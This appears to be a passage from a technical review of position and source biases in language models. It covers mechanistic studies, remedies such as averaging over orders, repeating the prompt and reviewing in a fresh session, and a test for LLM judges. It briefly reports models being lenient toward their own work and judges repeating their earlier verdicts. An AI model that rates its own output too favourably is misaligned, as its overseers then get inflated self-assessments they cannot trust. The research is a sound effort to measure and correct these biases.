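The theories predict how much influence each position has, but not which parts of a model produce that influence. One way to identify those parts is ablation, in which researchers disable a component and see what changes. They usually disable an attention head, one of several units in each layer that calculate attention separately.

Some attention heads give most of their attention to the first token of a prompt, called an attention sink, even when it carries little information. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention in the layers where this was strongest. This worsened free recall across the whole list, especially for the first item, but hardly changed performance on the running span task. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shaped curve.

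This suggests that attention sinks contribute to primacy. However, the intervention affected whole layers, and any disruption may impair performance less on a task that requires only a few recent items than on one that requires 64. The researchers partly addressed this by disrupting attention to other positions, which harmed recall only near those positions.

Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a prompt contains "Ban Pa Sak" and later "Ban Pa", an induction head can help the model continue with "Sak". In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on these heads. They gave four models a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of the 251st, and measured the probability each model assigned to every word in the list as the next word.

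Most of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the 251st. In the instruction-trained version of Mistral, that probability was 4.3 per cent with one induction head removed and 1.4 per cent with 100 removed. In Qwen it fell from 0.42 to 0.02 per cent. Llama had little preference for that word to begin with, so the probability could not fall much. Removing 100 other heads at random usually raised the probability, so general damage probably did not cause the fall. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), an earlier experiment on models trained for the purpose, removing about 5 per cent of the heads eliminated the effect.

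People who have just recalled a word from a list also tend to recall a neighbouring word next, but they favour the following word only slightly over the preceding one. The models strongly favoured the following word alone, and this tendency depends on an operation that works in only one direction.

Induction heads explain how a model continues a sequence, but not why it favours the beginning or end of a prompt. Removing them tended to strengthen recency, so they can't be the main cause of recency. *Beyond Semantics* suggests that attention sinks may influence which earlier occurrence an induction head selects, but its experiments don't test this. The models without attention also depended on some components more than others for recall. Disabling 5 to 10 per cent of their internal channels, chosen for their contribution to the correct continuation, reduced recall more than disabling channels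 at random.

Position effects don't seem to depend on the meaning of the text. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) examined position bias layer by layer and found that it persisted when the words were scrambled. This fits explanations based on architecture or general habits of prediction better than the idea that the model judges early or late statements to be more important.

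### Tracing the effect of an anchor

Activation patching is more precise than ablation, which can damage a model in ways unrelated to the question. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ only in the anchor, such as 20 and 80, then reruns the prompt containing 20 with one internal value replaced by the corresponding value from the run with 80. If the answer moves towards the one given after 80, that value carries some of the anchor's effect. The difference in logits that Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman calculate for anchors is a suitable measure of this shift.

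A large model has too many internal values to replace one at a time. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every replacement from a few runs by calculating how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each value. The estimate can be wrong when a replacement changes a value by a large amount, so researchers usually confirm the most important results with full patching.

Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting, can be used to attribute an effect to the parts of a prompt. A part's Banzhaf value is the average change in the answer when that part is added, taken over every combination of the other parts. Suppose a prompt may contain an anchor and a background sentence. The model estimates 50 with neither, 62 with only the anchor, 48 with only the background and 54 with both. The anchor adds 12 without the background and 6 with it, so its Banzhaf value is 9. These differences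 show that the anchor affects the estimate and that its effect depends on the background, but they don't show how the model processes the anchor.

A useful hint and an irrelevant number might pass through the same parts of a model. An experimenter could test whether the model treats them differently by patching values between two prompts, one that presents a number as a random output and one that presents the same number as a reference figure, as in Jhang's experiment.

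### What could explain source effects

Theories of position effects are more developed than any explanation of source effects. The position theories have no variable for who wrote the text, so their predictions from causal attention and residual connections would stay the same if an experimenter swapped the user and model markers and left every other token in place.

Gemma's earlier answer lost its influence when Kumaran and colleagues attributed it to another model without moving it, so position doesn't explain that effect. Position could still contribute to other source effects, because a model's own text usually comes late in a conversation. Copying by induction heads might help explain how an outdated setting or price gets from an old reply into a new one, but it wouldn't explain why the source matters, because these heads would match repeated tokens whoever wrote them.

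Training is a more promising explanation, because a turn marker has no meaning for a model before training. There is some evidence that training changes how models treat different sources. Post-training shifted the Llama family from favouring users' claims to favouring documents' claims. GPT-OSS 20B ranked another model's answers higher after St. Amand and colleagues trained it to identify that model's text as its own. Models can also learn to respond to boundaries in a text. When Chowdhury joined unrelated 300-token passages without separators, influence rose sharply at the joins in the trained model but not in the untrained one.

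These findings show that training can produce such effects, but not which property of the training data produces a self-correction blind spot or self-attribution bias. An experiment like Salvatore and colleagues' could test whether the blind spot comes from learning whose statements need correcting. Researchers could train some small models from scratch on conversations in which the assistant is almost always right and the user is often wrong, and others on conversations with the reverse pattern. If the explanation is correct, the blind spot should appear in the assistant's turn in the first group and in the user's turn in the second.

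Activation patching could then show where the effect arises in an existing model. Tsui's experiment presents the same error in the user's turn and in the model's turn. With the two prompts matched token by token, an experimenter could copy only the turn marker's representation from the prompt with the error in the user's turn into the prompt with the error in the model's turn. If the model then corrected the error, its response would depend on the marker itself. If it corrected the error only after the experimenter also copied the representations of the words in the wrong answer, the model would have processed those words differently depending on whose turn they were in.

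## Trials of ways to reduce the effects

Researchers have tried to reduce these effects by restating the numbers in a prompt, adding "Wait" after an error, removing the model's replies, averaging results over different orders, repeating the prompt, steering attention, starting a fresh conversation and asking for several estimates. Many of these trials measured only accuracy, which can improve even if the effect of placement or source stays the same.

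### Averaging over orders

One remedy for order effects is to ask the same question with the items in different orders and average the answers. An average over every possible order can't depend on any particular order, but the number of orders grows quickly, from 120 for five items to 3,628,800 for ten.

Averaging over a random sample of the orders takes less computation than averaging over all of them, and *Bias by Necessity* gives a formula for how many orders are needed. If the model's probability for an answer has a standard deviation of *C* across orders, the average over *k* random orders typically differs from the full average by about *C*/√*k*, so reducing this error to *ε* takes about *C*²/*ε*² orders.

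The standard deviation of a probability can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when half of the orders give 0 and the other half give 1. In that case, the preprint's own formula shows that an error of 0.01 takes 0.5²/0.01² = 2,500 orders, not the roughly 10,000 that the preprint reports. For the same error, a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 100 orders, and one of 0.05 takes 25.

Rotating the items can take even fewer calls. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, moves each of five answer options through every position, which takes 5 calls instead of the 120 needed to try every order. Suppose the first of three positions adds 10 percentage points to an option's probability and the last subtracts 10. Over three rotations, each option gains 10 points once and loses 10 once, so the bias cancels. This works only if a position has the same effect on every option. Yin and colleagues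 found that models could favour the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones, and rotation would not reliably cancel such a bias.

In practice, a few orders may provide most of the benefit. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score texts on a five-point scale and varied the order in which the prompt described the scores. If every score appears equally often in every position, a model without position bias would choose each position 20 per cent of the time. On one set of article summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4 per cent of the time and the first 11.5 per cent.

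The researchers compared three averages of ten scores: from ten balanced orders, from ten random orders, and from one order repeated ten times. The average from balanced orders agreed better with human ratings than the average from the repeated order in 8 of 12 combinations of model and text collection, and was not significantly worse in any. It had almost no advantage over the average from random orders. For the models that benefited, using three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten, and using five gave about 85 per cent.

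The improvement was mostly limited to judges with a strong position bias. On the article summaries, the correlation with human ratings rose by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B, which favoured the first position, but by only 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B, which hardly favoured any. Xu and colleagues repeated one order ten times to measure how much of the gain came from averaging alone. But their default temperature was 0, so the repeats gave nearly identical answers. The gain could therefore come from removing the bias, from averaging ten different answers, or from both.

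### Training a model to ignore order

Averaging requires several model calls for every question. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, tested whether training could achieve the same stability with a single call. They studied models that score up to 20 documents in one prompt, after which a program keeps only the documents above a certain score. Five trained models ranked documents about equally well. But when the researchers shuffled the documents, the average overlap between the sets each model kept was only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the model, where 1 means identical sets.

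Assigning candidates to several prompts in turn, rather than in blocks, improved the ranking but did not make the decisions measurably more stable. Always using the same order would make the result repeatable, but that result would still be only one of many the model could have given.

One training method has the model score the same documents in two orders and penalises differences between the scores. If a document scores 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, each score is 0.1 from the mean of 0.7, and the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. A second part of the training target keeps the scores close to a relevance rating. Without it, the model learned to give consistent scores that were unrelated to relevance.

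The trained model, using one order of the documents, kept more stable sets of them than an untrained model did when averaging over ten orders. The method roughly doubled the compute needed for each training step, but averaging adds compute to every question. The method reduces the effect of order without eliminating it, and a developer who can't train the model still has to average over several orders.

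### Repeating the question or the whole prompt

Causal attention prevents tokens from attending to later ones, but if a prompt appears twice, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias of Google Research tested this on seven models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025).

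When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, some of them losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gain did not come from length.

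The largest gains came on two tasks that the researchers designed to show the benefit. In one, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21 to 97 per cent. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. This fits the causal attention explanation, because with a single copy the model would process the options before the question.

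When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt, which may already provide the same benefit. The tests date from early 2025, so they provide little evidence about recent reasoning models.

Repeating the whole prompt doubled the input but did not make the answers longer. The researchers measured no extra delay except with the Claude models on very long prompts. If a prompt already fills more than half of the context window, a second copy won't fit.

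Repeating only the question seems to do much less. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) tested five models on 500 questions from each of three collections. They included the question one, three or five times in the prompt and found no significant improvement from repeating it. Putting the question both before and after the document didn't help either, although the models could then use the question while reading the document. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 per cent on one collection with the question only at the end and 69 per cent with it at both ends. On the other two collections, it scored 2 to 3 points lower with the question at both ends.

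These results suggest that having the question in advance makes little difference on ordinary reading tasks, where the answer is often in a single passage. A second copy of the whole prompt also lets the model process each part of the material with all the rest already in context, which may be why it helps more with finding an item's place in a list. But the two papers used different tasks, and neither compared the two kinds of repetition directly.

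Repeating the prompt could also strengthen an anchor, because it repeats any misleading numbers in the prompt. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) describes cases in which repeating a claim changed a model's answer. Leviathan and colleagues tested ordinary questions, so their results don't show whether the benefit of repetition would outweigh this risk.

### Steering attention

Another approach gives chosen parts of the prompt more influence while the model computes its answer. In *Self-Anchor* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025), a model writes a plan and then carries out each step with extra weight on the question and the current step. The name is unrelated to anchoring in judgement.

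For each new token, the method calculates the logits twice, once normally and once with the chosen text hidden. It then exaggerates the difference:

steered logit = *ω* × normal logit + (1 − *ω*) × logit with the text hidden

Suppose a token's logit is 2 normally and 1 with the question hidden. If *ω* is 1.5, the steered logit is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Tokens whose logits are higher when the question is visible therefore become more likely. The method adjusts *ω* at each step according to the model's confidence.

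On average, Self-Anchor did better than three prompting methods across six small and medium-sized open models and six sets of reasoning problems. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 73.0 with the plan alone and 76.7 with steering as well, so the plan provided three quarters of the improvement. On harder competition problems, the plan alone lowered the model's score from 44.5 to 40.9 per cent, and adding steering raised it to 52.5.

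The method generated 8 to 23 per cent fewer tokens per second than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, depending on the model. It also requires access to the logits, which users of commercial models often lack. In a sample of 200 failures, the researchers attributed 42 per cent to faulty reasoning, 36.5 per cent to misunderstanding the problem and the rest to calculation errors.

The researchers designed Self-Anchor partly because models can overlook text in the middle of a long context. But their main experiments measured accuracy without changing where information appeared in the prompt, so they don't show that steering the model's attention makes placement matter less. Steering attention towards the question could also make an anchor in the question influence the answer more.

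### Reviewing work in a fresh session

The simplest remedy for a model's leniency towards its own work is to ask for the review in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Five deliberate errors were then added to each item, 150 in total. The model reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

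The table gives precision, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
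| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but it beat a single review in the same session by only 1.5 points, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26).

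An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Its author later excluded one run of single reviews because 92 per cent of the recorded findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so he couldn't confirm that they came from the model. With that run included, all three comparisons would be significant. The fresh session ranked first in only one of the three runs.

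The design doesn't test the paper's conclusion that a second review helps only in a fresh session, because the fresh-session reviewer reviewed only once and never saw an earlier review. The fairest test of using a fresh session is the comparison with a single review in the same session, which showed no reliable gain. A second review in the same session did not help either. It may have scored poorly because the model could see its first review and looked for new problems instead of repeating the real ones. Testing the paper's conclusion would require two reviews in fresh sessions, with the second reviewer seeing the first review.

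Language also complicates the comparison, because the same-session reviews were in Korean, like the work itself, and the fresh ones were in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions, which could have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

The gain is much smaller than Khullar and colleagues' results for GPT-5's patches would suggest, but finding planted errors in a document is harder than rating a patch that obviously fails. The model also had not made these errors itself, and self-attribution bias was strongest for what a model had actually written.

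### What to keep from the history

A fresh review takes little compute because the reviewer reads about 5,000 tokens, according to the paper, while the conversation that produced the work often exceeds 50,000. But the reviewer can't check the work against requirements that appear only in the conversation. Fresh reviewers found 13 per cent of the errors that depended on where the work would be used, compared with 18 per cent for a single review in the same session. The paper did not test this difference for significance. Giving fresh reviewers the original request didn't help, and they found only 9 per cent of these errors.

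A description of what happened can sometimes replace the original text. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents built on small models that call a tool, see the call fail and then make the same call again. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference. Replacing the failed call with a description of the failure lowered the log-probability of repeating it by 13.2 nats, which divides the probability by about 550,000. When the models always chose their most likely next token, none of them repeated the call exactly.

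The description kept the information the agent needed and removed the wording it tended to copy. The one-sentence summaries in Huang, Choshen and colleagues' experiment may have helped for the same reason. However, a summary can leave out needed details, because whoever writes it has to know which ones will matter later.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second guess and averaging the two. To test whether a similar method would reduce bias in models, Jhang asked for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight, and took the weighted average.

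The method had opposite effects in different models. For anchors presented as random numbers, it reduced Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang also tested four other kinds of judgement:

- **Hindsight.** Models estimated how likely an outcome was, then learned that it had happened and had to reconstruct their prediction. With a single estimate, Gemini 3.8 Flash in its high reasoning setting ended 4.0 points below its original prediction on average. With five estimates, it ended 0.5 points above.
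- **Confirmation.** The prompt stated that an outcome had happened and asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been 100 per cent. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.
- **Base rates.** Models had to combine the frequency of a condition with a test result. They were already almost perfect with one estimate, and asking for five added about 1 point of error for Claude Sonnet 5.5.
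- **Conjunctions and defaults.** Asking for five estimates had no confirmed effect on whether models rated two events together as likelier than one of them alone, or on whether they favoured a preselected option. But it made three of the model configurations less responsive to informed advice, which deserved some weight.

The 45 planned tests also covered questions other than the number of estimates. Only the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error was clearly above the size that Jhang had set as meaningful.

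Averaging reduces only errors that differ between estimates. If five independent estimates each have a random error of about 10 points, their average has an error of about 10/√5, or 4.5. But if an anchor pulls all five up by 10 points, the average is still 10 points too high. The model also writes the five estimates one after another, so the first can influence the later ones.

The way a model is asked for an answer can also change its estimates. Jhang compared four ways of asking in a follow-up with four other model configurations. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on problems that require Bayes' rule and on problems that require the average success rate of two groups.

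| What the model had to write | Bayes' rule | Group averages |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic steps and one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for weights increased the error on the Bayes' rule problems by 2.75 points, mainly because it led the models to write worse estimates. Combining those estimates with the weights instead of a simple average changed the error by only 0.05 points.

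Using several weighted estimates improved the group averages only because of one model, Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. Without that model, the average error was 2.8 points higher than with a single estimate. Writing out the arithmetic worked far better on both kinds of problem, but it requires a calculation to write out, which a question about an unfamiliar quantity may not have.

Jhang also tried to stop models from copying percentages in the prompt by having them answer on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. The share of answers that repeated one of those percentages fell from 31 to 1 per cent, but the average error rose by 6.8 points. A remedy can therefore remove the visible sign of a bias while making the answers less accurate.

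### Telling a model to ignore something

Instructions are easy to add to a prompt, but those tested so far have had little effect. In Lou and Sun's anchoring study, one failed to reduce anchoring in the stronger GPT models. In the hindsight experiment, Jhang asked models to reconstruct their prediction with and without an instruction to set the outcome aside. The instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash in its high setting by 0.9.

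The instruction moved Gemini's reconstructed predictions further from the originals, from about 3 points below them to about 4 points below. A developer who assumed that knowing the outcome always raises an estimate would have counted this drop as an improvement.

Jhang cites work by Christian and Mazor (2026) that distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from keeping the information out of its context. A number that isn't in the context can't act as an anchor, so removing it is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it when the developer can identify the number and the task doesn't need it.

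### A test with 100 pairs

A developer who uses a model as a judge can measure both kinds of effect with 100 pairs of answers. In the first part of the test, the model judges each pair in two separate conversations, once with answer A first and once with answer B first. The counts below are invented.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first position |
|---|---|---|
| A wins both times | 38 | 38 |
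| B wins both times | 30 | 30 |
| The answer shown first wins both times | 24 | 48 |
| The answer shown second wins both times | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 116 of 200 |

The verdict reverses in 32 per cent of the pairs (24 + 8), and the first position wins 58 per cent of the time (116 of 200). With only 100 pairs, the true share of reversed verdicts could plausibly be between about 23 and 41 per cent.

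The order decides the overall winner. If A always came first, it would win 38 + 24 = 62 pairs, but if it always came second, it would win only 38 + 8 = 46. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends counting a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the order is swapped. A then wins 38 pairs and B wins 30, with 32 ties. Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls, and almost a third of the pairs are left undecided.

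Some reversals may be random. To estimate how many, the developer can rerun one of the orders with an identical prompt. If 10 verdicts change, chance could account for roughly a third of the 32 reversals. The preference for the first position is harder to explain by chance. If reversals were equally likely to favour either position, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

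The second part uses the same pairs to test the effect of the model's earlier answer. After the model judges a pair, the user shows the two answers in the opposite order and asks again in the same conversation. The model's earlier turn contains its first verdict in one version, and "xx" replaces that verdict in the other, as in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. The labels A and B have to stay with the same answers when the order changes, and A should come first in half of the initial questions.

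Suppose the verdict reverses in 31 pairs when the first verdict is hidden and in 9 when it is visible. The judge looks more consistent in the second case, but the first verdict already depended on the order, and the judge may be repeating it. The developer can check by counting how often the final verdict favours the answer that came first in the initial question. If it does so in well over half of the pairs when the first verdict is visible, the judge has carried its original position bias into the final verdict.

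A third version can test whether the verdict's stated source matters. The first verdict stays in the same place, but the user attributes it to another model. This version and the earlier one with a visible verdict should state the same accuracy for the verdict's author, so that only the stated source differs. If the number of reversals rises from 9 to around 31, the model was following the verdict because it treated the verdict as its own. If the number stays near 9, any visible verdict would have had the same effect.
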